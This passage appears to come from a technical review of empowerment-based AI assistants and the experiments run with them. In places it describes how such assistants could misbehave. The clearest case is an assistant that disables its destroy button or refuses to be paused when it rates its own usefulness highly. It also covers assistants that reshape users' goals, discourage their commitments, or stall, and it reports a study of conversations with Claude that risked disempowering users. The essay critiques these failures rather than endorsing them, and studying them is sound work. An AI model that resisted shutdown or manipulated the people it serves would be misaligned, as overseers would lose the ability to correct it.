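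An assistant that discounts the future so steeply that it optimizes mostly for the next few minutes will not make people save for decades, but it will watch over them too closely. Cannell suggests matching the assistant's discount rate to the person's own. One commenter doubts that any fixed cutoff would work, because a short one would make the assistant neglect the future and a long one would make it hoard. The right horizon also differs between tasks such as landing a spacecraft and choosing a career.

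Changing when the assistant calculates the score helps more. If the assistant calculates it only once, while the person is still in the hall, the 13 possible histories include all 12 in which the person enters a room. Being able to commit then counts as an option, and the assistant would lose points by preventing it. But people's circumstances change, so an assistant that works with someone for years has to recalculate. Whenever it does, the person's existing commitments count as losses, so the assistant has a reason to discourage the next commitment before the recalculation.

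The commenters' hardest case is a person who, after a very long and full life, decides to die. Cannell predicts that an AI that maximized only this person's empowerment would oppose the decision. He thinks the AI would be right, because most people who want to die are suffering and would choose relief instead if they could. Another commenter answers that some countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the moral choice. The person who raised the case has a broader objection that doesn't depend on whether euthanasia is right, which is that an AI that maximizes someone's empowerment opposes any reduction in it, however small. They conclude that the design has failed if people have to overpower the AI or bargain with it whenever they want to give something up.

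### Widening the channel

An assistant can also raise the score by giving a person's movements more effects. Cannell acknowledges this problem for the original definition, which measures influence on what the agent observes. In a world made of text, a command that repeats whatever you type gives you nearly the maximum score, which is 5 bits per keystroke on a 32-key keyboard, even though you have achieved nothing. A mirror does much the same in a physical world. To fix this, he proposes measuring influence on the state of the world instead.

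That deals with the mirror, but devices are part of the state of the world. Ten lamps that each follow one of your fingers would give you up to 10 bits at every moment, more than the board of switches gives in three steps, but you could no longer move a finger without changing the lighting. With a longer horizon, the lamps would earn no credit if their present setting makes no difference later. The assistant could then install a recorder that stores the positions of all ten fingers once a second. This would produce 864,000 bits a day, and the record would still exist in a hundred years. Designers could exclude lamps and recorders from the variables that count, but they would again be deciding which effects matter.

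One commenter describes a more extreme case, in which the AI forces a human to sit in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Different actions lead to different universes, so the human has enormous influence, but like the Little Alchemy players who saw only nonsense names, they have no idea which action leads where.

Cannell discusses a related problem. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency if you typed it now, so a naive calculation treats the money as yours. He proposes counting only what an agent could realistically work out how to do. This would exclude the money and the box, but not the lamps, which anyone can understand. It would also make the score depend on how well the person thinks, which would give the assistant a reason to change how they think.

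### Changing the person

Cannell expects some of this. He thinks a powerful AI would at first gain more by improving itself than by improving people, though it could also gain easily by persuading them to seek more power. Later, human minds might become the bottleneck, and the AI would try to alter them. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, and accepts that they might remove some human values. He also finds it plausible that the AI would favor people becoming software and the biological population shrinking.

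A commenter imagines an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday or brainwashing the person into wanting power, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday on. Both raise the person's later empowerment, and the commenter doesn't see how the formula would distinguish between them. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than the person would do better to produce the wealth itself, and would have no reason to change the person's goals, except perhaps to make the person more patient.

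This reply is right about potential empowerment at a single moment, because what a person could do with £10,000 doesn't depend on what they want to do with it. But what they want affects how much of it they will have next year. An assistant that has to keep empowerment high over time gains by making a generous person "more patient", in the sense of turning them into a miser, which could change their life completely. The gain is larger over a longer horizon.

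Optimizing effective empowerment gives an assistant a more direct reason to change people. It could raise the habitual commuter's score from 0 to 2.81 bits by persuading them to choose among the seven buses at random. Discounting doesn't remove this incentive, because the gain is immediate.

The essay's main safeguard is that the AI must preserve a person's identity, since it can't empower someone who no longer exists. One commenter points out that the AI would treat this as a constraint and change everything about the person that the constraint didn't cover. The resulting person would still pass the designers' test of identity but would act like any other power-seeker. Designers could instead forbid the AI to influence the person's goals at all, but they would then have to allow for teachers, friends and good books, which also change what people want.

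### People who want to learn

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al.) gives a mathematical reason why influencing the world can conflict with being influenced by it. It defines an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions, which is the formula for closed-loop empowerment with the two sequences exchanged. Plasticity can be high when an agent bases each action on what it has just seen, and is zero when the agent always does the same thing.

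Their result follows from a conservation law. Apart from a detail about which side acts first, the influence of actions on observations and the influence of observations on actions add up to the mutual information between the two sequences:

I(A→O) + I(O→A) = I(A;O)

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, so the sum has an upper limit, which depends on the number of possible actions and observations and the length of the period.

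Suppose a woman checks ten times whether a lamp is on, which gives her at most 10 bits of information. If she tosses a coin before each check and sets the lamp accordingly, her influence on it is the full 10 bits, but nothing she sees affects what she does. If the lamp is random and she copies each reading with her next action, she is highly plastic but has no influence on the lamp. She can use some readings for influence and others for plasticity, but she can't maximize both.

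This theorem concerns effective empowerment and applies only when one measures both directions over the same period. The conflict arises only near the limit, as Hadi explains in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, notes from a seminar where Abel presented the work. An agent that is low in both can increase either without reducing the other. Over a whole life, a person's observations contain so many bits that hardly anyone is likely to be near the limit.

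The conflict is more serious over short periods. A piano student has to let the teacher's corrections determine what she plays next, so an assistant that maximized her influence during the lesson would have her instruct the teacher. Maximizing her influence over a longer period mostly solves this, because playing well gives her more options later. Cannell similarly regards curiosity as a means to empowerment. The problem returns if the assistant discounts those later options too heavily.

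The horizon doesn't help someone whose learning leads to no further influence, such as a retired man who studies Sumerian because he finds it beautiful. Nor does it show what a life would lack if everything responded to one's wishes. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. A friend who always did what you wanted would have no influence of their own over you, so they could never change your mind.

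A person can learn without having any plasticity, however. Abel and colleagues note that plasticity is zero in any deterministic environment, because nothing there could have turned out differently. By their definition, someone who reads a printed book in such a world has no plasticity, even if the book transforms them. Abel and colleagues suggest a version that measures changes in an agent's beliefs or memory instead of its actions. A designer could similarly count what a person knows among the outcomes they can influence, so that a choice of what to study would raise their empowerment. But a choice between two books would still be worth 1 bit, whether or not either was worth reading.

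Maximizing plasticity instead of empowerment would be no better. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) shows how an agent could do this. In a world with two states and two actions, the agent ended up with no empowerment and about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1. In another test, it chose a room where every action sent it to a random place over one where it could move freely.

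## Building and testing assistants that raise empowerment

Researchers have built several assistants that try to raise a person's empowerment, and in short tests most of them helped. An early proposal came from Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, who wanted general rules for robots that work near people. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must otherwise protect itself. A real robot can't apply these laws because it doesn't know what counts as harm, and even lawyers argue about that. Salge and Polani replaced each law with a channel capacity that the robot tries to keep high:

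| Asimov's law | Replacement | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't harm humans | Human empowerment | The person's actions | The person's sensors |
| Obey humans | Transfer empowerment | The person's actions | The robot's sensors |
| Protect yourself | Robot empowerment | The robot's actions | The robot's sensors |

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot would move there, though nobody has told it anything about lasers. Standing there doesn't raise the person's empowerment while they are too far away to reach the beam within the horizon.

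Transfer empowerment is a loose replacement for obedience. If a robot copies whichever of five moves a person makes, the person can bring about five different robot positions, and transfer empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If it ignores the person, transfer empowerment is 0. But a robot that steps left whenever the person steps right, and so on for the other moves, also scores 2.32 bits, because the score depends only on whether each move leads reliably to a different position. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn how such a robot responds and then direct it with gestures. That may work for five moves, but it falls short of following an order.

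Salge and Polani also describe a computer game in which Guckelsberger and colleagues controlled the player's companion with a weighted sum of similar quantities. When two enemies attacked, the companion first escaped, then rescued the player, and finally defended itself. Unlike Asimov's laws, a weighted sum has no strict order of priority, so a large enough gain for the robot can outweigh a loss for the human. The companion also avoided standing where the player could shoot it, because it modeled the player as equally likely to take any action, so the researchers had to add an assumption that the player would not kill it.

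Salge and Polani offer their rules as heuristics, not as a complete ethics for robots. They point out that the robot needs a model of what the person can sense and do. They also point out that empowerment calculated over a short horizon includes the restrictions that environmental laws place on people now, but not the later damage those laws prevent.

### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues turned human empowerment into a reward for training assistants:

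reward = ordinary task reward + c × estimate of the person's empowerment

The weight c determines how much empowerment matters. The first test used a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, who moves towards a goal whenever the way is clear. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. To estimate empowerment, it simulates 1,000 random sequences of moves and takes the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements.

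The alternative was an assistant that guesses the goal from the person's movements. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials of each version. The table gives the success rate and, for successful trials, the average number of steps the person took:

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
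| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Considers every cell a possible goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |

Guessing the person's goal works best when the assistant's list of possible goals is short and correct. When the list is long or wrong, the assistant sometimes puts a block on top of the real goal. The person then waits next to the block, which gives the assistant no new evidence, and neither of them moves again. The empowering assistant avoids getting stuck this way, but it is slower because it clears space in general rather than the path the person needs.

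For the lander game, a computer had to estimate empowerment while someone was playing, so Du and colleagues used the rough proxy described earlier, the variance of the craft's final position over random continuations. This variance can rank situations in the opposite order from empowerment measured in bits. A craft that can reach only two points, 20 metres apart, has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 100 square metres. If it could reach any of 21 points spaced a metre apart along the same line, it would have 4.39 bits but a variance of only about 37 square metres. Random gusts of wind also raise the variance without giving the pilot more influence. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes the noise is the same everywhere.

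The variance bonus still helped people land. Du and colleagues had twenty people practise for 25 rounds and then play 50 rounds with each of two copilots, without telling them how the copilots differed. Both copilots were rewarded for landing in the right place, and one also received the variance bonus. People landed successfully 17% of the time with the plain copilot and 33% of the time with the one that received the bonus (p < 0.0001).

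Part of this gain may reflect how poor the plain copilot was, since it sometimes took over and steered away from the goal. In simulations, a pilot who pressed the wrong control 30% of the time landed 11.6% of attempts alone, 8.5% with the plain copilot and 30.7% with the empowering one. The researchers don't report how often the human players landed without help.

The players agreed that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher on average for leaving them enough control (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions (p = 0.175). Their comments suggest that it steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters. A reward meant to increase people's control clearly improved their landings, but they may not have felt more in control.

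### Waiting for the cook

Random continuations stop working when there are many possible outcomes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) instead trains an assistant to raise effective empowerment, using the contrastive estimate described earlier. At each step, the assistant's reward is approximately

log [p(later state | current state, person's action) ÷ p(later state | current state)]

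The assistant therefore gets a higher reward when knowing what the person just did makes the later state easier to predict. It adds up these rewards, discounting later ones, so it will take a step now that gives the person more influence later. A version that used only the immediate reward did much worse.

On the grid, the new method and Du and colleagues' method ended up about equally good with two blocks. With five or more, the new method did better, while the older one did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random. The researchers then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The person was a program that imitated recorded human play. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

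| Kitchen | Raises effective empowerment | Infers the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The rival methods are weak baselines, since neither clearly beats random behaviour in any kitchen. The empowering assistant scored 21% to 40% higher than random behaviour, a real but less dramatic gain.

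In one example of what the assistant learned, there are two pots, one nearly full and one empty. The assistant waits until the person puts an onion into the empty pot, then adds another to the same pot. Filling the other pot might well produce soup sooner, but following the person gives their choice of pot a larger effect. Whether that is good help depends on whether the person cares more about choosing the pot or getting soup quickly.

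### Does more empowerment mean more reward?

The paper also has a theorem that relates effective empowerment, E, to the average reward, J, that people get when they work with the assistant:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably a person picks better actions. A person with β = 0 acts at random, and a person with a very high β almost always takes the best action. The theorem uses natural logarithms, so each unit of E is about 1.44 bits. J lies between 0 and 1.

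The proof works roughly like this. Over a very long horizon, where a person ends up depends on their goal rather than their starting point. An action then predicts the distant future only to the extent that it reveals that goal. It can reveal the goal only if the person favours some actions over others, and on this model they do so only when those actions bring more reward. High effective empowerment therefore requires rewards to be within reach.

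Besides the long horizon and the model of choice, the theorem assumes that every state can eventually be reached and that people's rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, so that a person is as likely to want one state as any other. The hall with four doors and a board of useless switches breaks both assumptions, since nobody can leave a room and the person has no interest in the switches. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an assistant that locks the doors. It covers people who might want any pattern of switches as much as anything else, and who would therefore have a use for the switches.

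Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a minimum for the average reward. With β = 10, that minimum is 0.27 when effective empowerment is 1 and 0.54 when it is 4. An assistant could raise this minimum from 0.27 to 0.54 while the person's actual reward fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that actions can reveal at most (β/e)² about the goal when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but then multiplies this limit by the square of the average reward, which makes it stricter than the argument justifies. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a person with β = 1 knows which. They pick the right door 73% of the time, so their choice reveals 0.16 bits about where the prize is. The stricter limit would allow only 0.10 bits. Multiplying this way is valid if the person almost always gets the full reward. The example breaks the theorem's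 assumption that rewards are evenly spread, so it doesn't refute the theorem, but the theorem needs a better proof before anyone relies on it.

### Writing the predictable text

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These models often start well but write too much. The extra code relies on assumptions the programmer didn't intend, so the programmer has to find the mistake and delete it. Ellis and colleagues train the assistant to write the routine parts and stop when there is a decision to make.

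1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how probable each token (a short piece of text) after the cut is, given the code so far. This model doesn't see the problem that the program solves.
3. Add up −log₂ of these probabilities, and stop before the total reaches a threshold, η.
4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point and no further.

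The connection to empowerment takes one line of algebra. Let s be the text so far, A what the programmer types next, and S⁺ the text at some later time. Then

I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s) ≤ H(A | s)

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. If anyone could guess what the programmer will type next, H(A | s) is close to zero, so the programmer's effective empowerment is too. By this measure, the programmer loses nothing if the assistant types it for them.

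Calculating H(A | s) exactly would require knowing how likely the programmer is to type each possible continuation. Ellis and colleagues instead estimate it as −log₂ of the probability that the language model gives to what the programmer typed. This estimate is rough because it uses a single sample. If a programmer chooses one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when they choose the common option and 3.32 bits when they choose the rare one.

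To see where the assistant stops, take an example that Ellis and colleagues include in the assistant's instructions. A programmer is writing a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. They have stored the numbers in a table called `numMap` and have just begun a loop over the list. Suppose the rest of their program, and the probabilities that the language model assigns to it, are as follows (the probabilities are invented):

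| What the programmer wrote next | Probability | Bits | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `complement = target - nums[i]` | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| `if complement in numMap` | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| `and numMap[complement] != i:` | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| `return [i, numMap[complement]]` | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.71 |
| `raise ValueError("no pair")` | 0.05 | 4.32 | 6.03 |

At the 0.32-bit threshold Ellis and colleagues used in their simulations, the training example ends after the first line, as does the suggestion in their instructions. At the 4-bit threshold they used in the study with people, the example continues until the programmer has to decide what happens when no two numbers add up to the target. The whole suggestion must have a probability of at least 80% under the lower threshold, but only about 6% under the higher one. So the claim that the assistant stops at important decisions depends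 heavily on the value of η.

It also depends on unpredictable text being important. Whatever the programmer types normally stays in the file, so the later text shows what they typed. H(A | S⁺, s) is then zero, and effective empowerment equals the entropy. Choosing whether to name a variable `count` or `total` therefore counts as much as choosing whether the program deletes a customer's files, if the options in each choice are equally likely.

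Predictable actions can also matter a great deal. Nearly everyone at a wedding can guess that the bride will say "I do", so her answer has almost no entropy, but nobody would want an assistant to give it for her. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that automatically take an action when the person would predictably have taken it. That is sensible for routine code but not for a loyal party member's vote.

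### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models on programs for 4,138 competition problems. They tested them on 554 other problems, with a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, playing the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows how many problems it solved with each assistant:

| Assistant model | Stops at the threshold | Trained to write the next 10 tokens | Trained to write the next 20 tokens | Untrained |
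|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

This large and consistent advantage shows that choosing where to stop matters, since the fixed-length assistants learned from the same programs. The empowering assistant also did best on a score that gives a correct program less credit the more text the programmer had to read or write. The 2025 abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over ordinary training. That looks too high, because the improvement over training on the next 20 tokens ranged from 31% to 191% across both of the simulated programmers that Ellis and colleagues tried.

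There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the simulation results to people. The assistants were trained on programs written by Gemma, the same model that played the programmer they were tested with. The tables also don't include a programmer working alone, so they show which assistant is best but not how much any of them helps.

When another model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer, it accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to ten tokens and 32% of those from the empowering version. Yet it solved only 16% of the problems with the first assistant, compared with 28% with the second. A programmer may accept many suggestions just because they are short and harmless, even if they help little.

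### The study with 18 programmers

Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to each solve one of two Python problems. In one, a player must avoid lava while walking around a grid, and in the other, a keyboard has unusual keys that change what it types. Participants first spent up to 25 minutes on their problem without help, then up to 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. One was a Llama model trained with the empowerment method, and the other was the same model without that training, with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

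| | Empowering assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

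The 78% is 14 of 18 participants. If participants had no real preference, 14 or more would favour the empowering assistant about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.240). The acceptance rate was 31% higher for the empowering assistant (p = 0.0002), although participants rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from both assistants.

Multiplying the acceptance rates by the number of suggestions shows that each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from the empowering assistant and about 21 from the other. Participants preferred the empowering assistant even though it did less. The version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML interprets this as people enjoying an assistant that does the easy work and leaves them the interesting part. That fits the notes on the project website,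 where Ellis and colleagues write that the untrained assistant often made wrong assumptions about what the user wanted.

A simpler explanation is that people dislike interruptions. The empowering assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long. People might have been just as pleased with an assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions but ended them at arbitrary points. The simulations partly tested this by including assistants with fixed-length suggestions, but the study with people did not. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants solved the problem faster or more often with one assistant than with the other.

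### What these results say about wellbeing

The experimenters assigned all of these goals, whether landing a craft, making soup or passing a set of tests. The assistants in the lander game didn't know the goal, but the experimenters did and could check whether people reached it. People mostly choose their own goals, and much of the dispute about wellbeing is over whether getting what they choose is good for them, which these experiments didn't test.

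Of these, the question about which assistant people would most enjoy using comes closest to measuring wellbeing. Most theories of wellbeing give enjoyment some weight, but a preference formed in 15 minutes may not last. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt short-term approval. They used an automated, privacy-preserving method to examine 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude for signs that it might be disempowering the user. They define disempowerment as having false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind of severe risk, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received more approval than average.

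In some of these conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the replies word for word. Some users who sent such messages later regretted it and felt the words weren't theirs. The ratings come from people who chose to give feedback, and Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for harm, because they can't see what happened afterwards. They also acknowledge that people may really want to defer to an AI. Still, if users tend to approve of conversations that put their judgement at risk, approval is poor evidence that an assistant is empowering them.

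A measure in bits might miss this harm as well. Someone who sends a message that an AI wrote could still have written their own, so their potential empowerment is the same as before. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about a person who asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest. If the draft misrepresents the person's view, it disempowers them by the paper's definition, even though they are just as able to write to the council as before.

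Longer tests could settle some of this. Researchers could follow programmers for a year to see whether they finish the projects they care about, can still work without the assistant, and are glad they used it. Losing a skill isn't always bad. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Programmers may likewise be fine if they forget how to write routine code, but they still need to be able to judge whether code is safe.

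These tests reveal little about the failures that theory predicts for a powerful optimizer, because the assistants optimized so weakly. Ellis and colleagues' assistant learns where to stop in programs that already exist. It doesn't search for situations that give the programmer more influence, and it has no way to add useless switches or hold anyone back from a commitment. The Overcooked assistant had more freedom, but its partner was a program whose habits the assistant couldn't change, so it had nothing to gain from trying to make the cook more ambitious. In the lander game, the best weight on the variance bonus was 0.001, in a range that went up to 10, and the copilot also earned a reward for landing. The hovering described earlier began only when Du and colleagues set the weight too high.

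## Replacing influence with the ability to reach goals

An assistant that maximizes empowerment may lock four doors that a person wants to use to keep seven useless switches working. One fix is to count the goals the person could reach instead of the effects they could have. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposed such a measure. Their *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026) revised it and derived most of its form from axioms. The assistant goes through a list of things that people might want and works out how well this person could get each one. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to guessing what the person wants at the moment, because people's goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

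### Calculating goal-attainment power

A goal here is a set of states of the world, namely those in which the person has what they want. The first step is to calculate C(s, g), the chance of reaching goal g from state s, with a discount for delay:

C(s, g) = 1, if state s satisfies g

C(s, g) = 0, if everything has ended without reaching g

C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, otherwise

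The discount factor γ is a little below 1. To find the average, the assistant must model what the person would do if they wanted g and what everyone else, including the assistant, would do.

Suppose a woman wants to get through a door that sticks half the time, and she has time for two tries. With γ = 0.9, C is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 before the second try. Before the first, it is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 0.65. Without discounting, C before the first try would be 0.75.

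The second step combines all the goals on the list into the person's goal-attainment power, in bits:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. If a person can reach k goals for certain and no others, each of the k contributes 1 to the sum and the power is log₂ k. With four working doors and four rooms as the possible goals, the power is 2 bits. The switches add nothing because none of the goals involves them.

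For a lamp, with "on" and "off" as the possible goals, ζ = 2 and no discounting, the results are:

| Lamp | Chance of "on" if wanted | Chance of "off" if wanted | Goal-attainment power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch always works | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Switch fails one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Always off | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| On or off at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit | 0 bits |

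The last row shows why ζ is set to 2. With k possible outcomes, a person who fully controls the result has log₂ k bits of power. If chance alone decides, with equal odds, the person has −log₂ k bits, which is equally far from zero. Negative values appear here because the table counts only later outcomes. In the general version, every state must satisfy at least one goal on the list, so the present state always adds 1 to the sum and power never falls below zero.

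### What the axioms fix

For a single goal, the axioms don't fully determine the formula. They require, for example, that C depend only on the probabilities of what happens and that it be zero exactly when the person can't reach the goal. Many formulas satisfy these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham openly pick the simplest. The axioms for combining goals are more restrictive, and lead to the formula in four stages:

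1. The score depends on how attainable the goals are and not on which goals they are. It rises when any goal becomes more attainable, unreachable goals don't affect it, and goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect how those situations compare. The score must then be based on a sum over goals of some increasing function of C.
2. Shifting attainability from a harder goal to an easier one raises the score. The function must therefore curve upwards.
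3. Delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher. The function must therefore be C^ζ, up to a constant factor, with ζ greater than 1.
4. When two parts of life have nothing to do with each other, their scores add. This requires a logarithm.

The second condition is the most debatable. Heitzig and Potham motivate it by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes, worth 1 bit, with a choice between two coin tosses, worth 0 bits. The tosses have four possible outcomes, each with a chance of one half if its coin is chosen. The condition seems right in this case, but it also covers a woman who has a 50% chance of becoming a nurse if she tries, and a 50% chance of becoming a teacher if she tries that instead. If her chances change to 90% for nursing and 10% for teaching, her power rises by 0.71 bits, even if she has always wanted to teach.

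The fourth condition has a problem that empowerment already had. The woman who loses her vote between two candidates but goes from 16 television channels to 64 still gains 1 bit, because she could reach 2 × 16 = 32 combinations before and can reach 64 now.

### Menus, confirmations and labels

Goal-attainment power takes account of people's mistakes, and this changes what an assistant would do. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the assistant decides how many options to offer. The person is more likely to pick the option they want than any other single option, by a factor of e^β, so with k options they pick it with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). A higher β means a more reliable chooser. Power is then

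I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best menu size of k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19.1:

| Options | Chance of picking the wanted one | Goal-attainment power | log₂ of the number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 bits | 5.64 bits |
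| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

An assistant that maximized empowerment would keep adding options, so a limit of 19 is an improvement. But at this supposedly best size, a person with β = 3 picks the wrong option 47% of the time. When ζ is 2, the best menu gives the person only slightly more than an even chance of getting what they want, however good they are at choosing. Designers who find that too low could raise ζ. With ζ = 10 and β = 3, the best menu has two options.

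Another example explains when an assistant should ask for confirmation. The person wants either A or B and says the wrong thing with probability ε. The assistant commits in advance to acting after an order and k − 1 confirmations, and starts again if the answers conflict. The discounted chance that the person gets what they want is

C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / [1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)]

With γ = 0.99 and a 10% error rate, C is 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so asking once is best. (The 2025 paper gives two as the best number of requests here, but the formula in the 2026 paper gives one.) By the same formula, the assistant should obey at once if the error rate is 1% and ask twice if it is 30%. At 48% it should ask only once, because people that unreliable so often fail to confirm a correct order. The model assumes that each error is independent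 of the last, but someone who has misunderstood what a command does will confirm it every time.

This example assumes that the assistant maximizes only the person's power at the start. If it also counts later power, it has a reason to postpone anything irreversible, much like the copilot that hovered instead of landing. In the hall with four doors, each step of delay lowers the person's power by 0.03 bits (with γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2), whereas entering a room lowers it from about 2 bits to 0, so the new measure still rewards some stalling. The assistant can't gain by keeping the doors shut for good, because the person would then have no chance of reaching any room and would get no power from having the rooms nearby.

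Goal-attainment power also depends on what the person knows. Suppose an assistant has one button for tea and one for coffee, but no labels. The person can only guess, so they have a one-half chance of reaching either goal, and their power is −1 bit. With labels it is 1 bit. Empowerment is 1 bit either way, because each button reliably does something different. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their assistant would make binding promises about how it will respond to commands. They also conclude that it would usually follow social norms, since people plan on the assumption that others will.

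Heitzig and Potham also tried the measure in a small grid world, where a locked door kept a simulated person from their goal. The assistant didn't know the goal, and every open cell counted as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. This is a good sign, but the task was easy in an important way, because opening the door helped with almost any possible goal.

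### Pausing and destroying the assistant

People who rely on an assistant need to be able to stop it. Heitzig and Potham examine an assistant that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button gives the person a choice, which adds 1 bit. But the person loses the assistant's help while it is paused, and loses it permanently if they destroy it. Heitzig and Potham find that the assistant will usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, unless it is very helpful or expects people to use the buttons often.

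How often is too often? For one person, and with the formula's two aversion parameters set to 1, the objective treats each moment as a loss of 2^(−I). A moment at 0 bits costs 1, a moment at 1 bit costs one half, and so on. Let d be the number of bits the assistant's help is worth, and p the chance that the person has it paused at any given step. Comparing total losses with and without the pause button shows that the assistant will leave it working only if

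γ p (2ᵈ − 1) < 1

With γ = 0.99, this gives the following limits:

| Value of the assistant's help | Most often it will accept being paused |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any amount |
| 2 bits | 34% of the time |
| 3 bits | 14% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |

The paper's own simulation of the 10-bit case puts the limit near one step in 11, about 90 times as high. The difference arises because the paper's proof raises the number of bits to a power, whereas its stated objective raises 2 to the power of the number of bits. Under the stated objective, a very useful assistant would tolerate almost no interruption. The limit is stricter for the destroy button. If an assistant's help is worth 2 bits and its user pauses it 10% of the time, the button stays on only if the chance of someone pressing it is below about 0.1% per step.

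Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They add that it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, since the assistant refuses only when refusing increases human power as the formula measures it. That defence is weak, because people most need an off switch when the assistant's measurements are wrong. The value d is the assistant's own estimate of how useful it is, so an assistant that overrates itself will be harder to stop.

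They do suggest a partial remedy. Designers could make the assistant plan as though, at every step, it had a small chance of breaking down or of turning into an agent that minimizes human power. This would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it, and presumably to leave them a way to destroy it.

### How goal-attainment power relates to empowerment

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, from November 2026, connects the two measures through a third. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that then happens, or how much an observer could learn about what the person wanted by watching. The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

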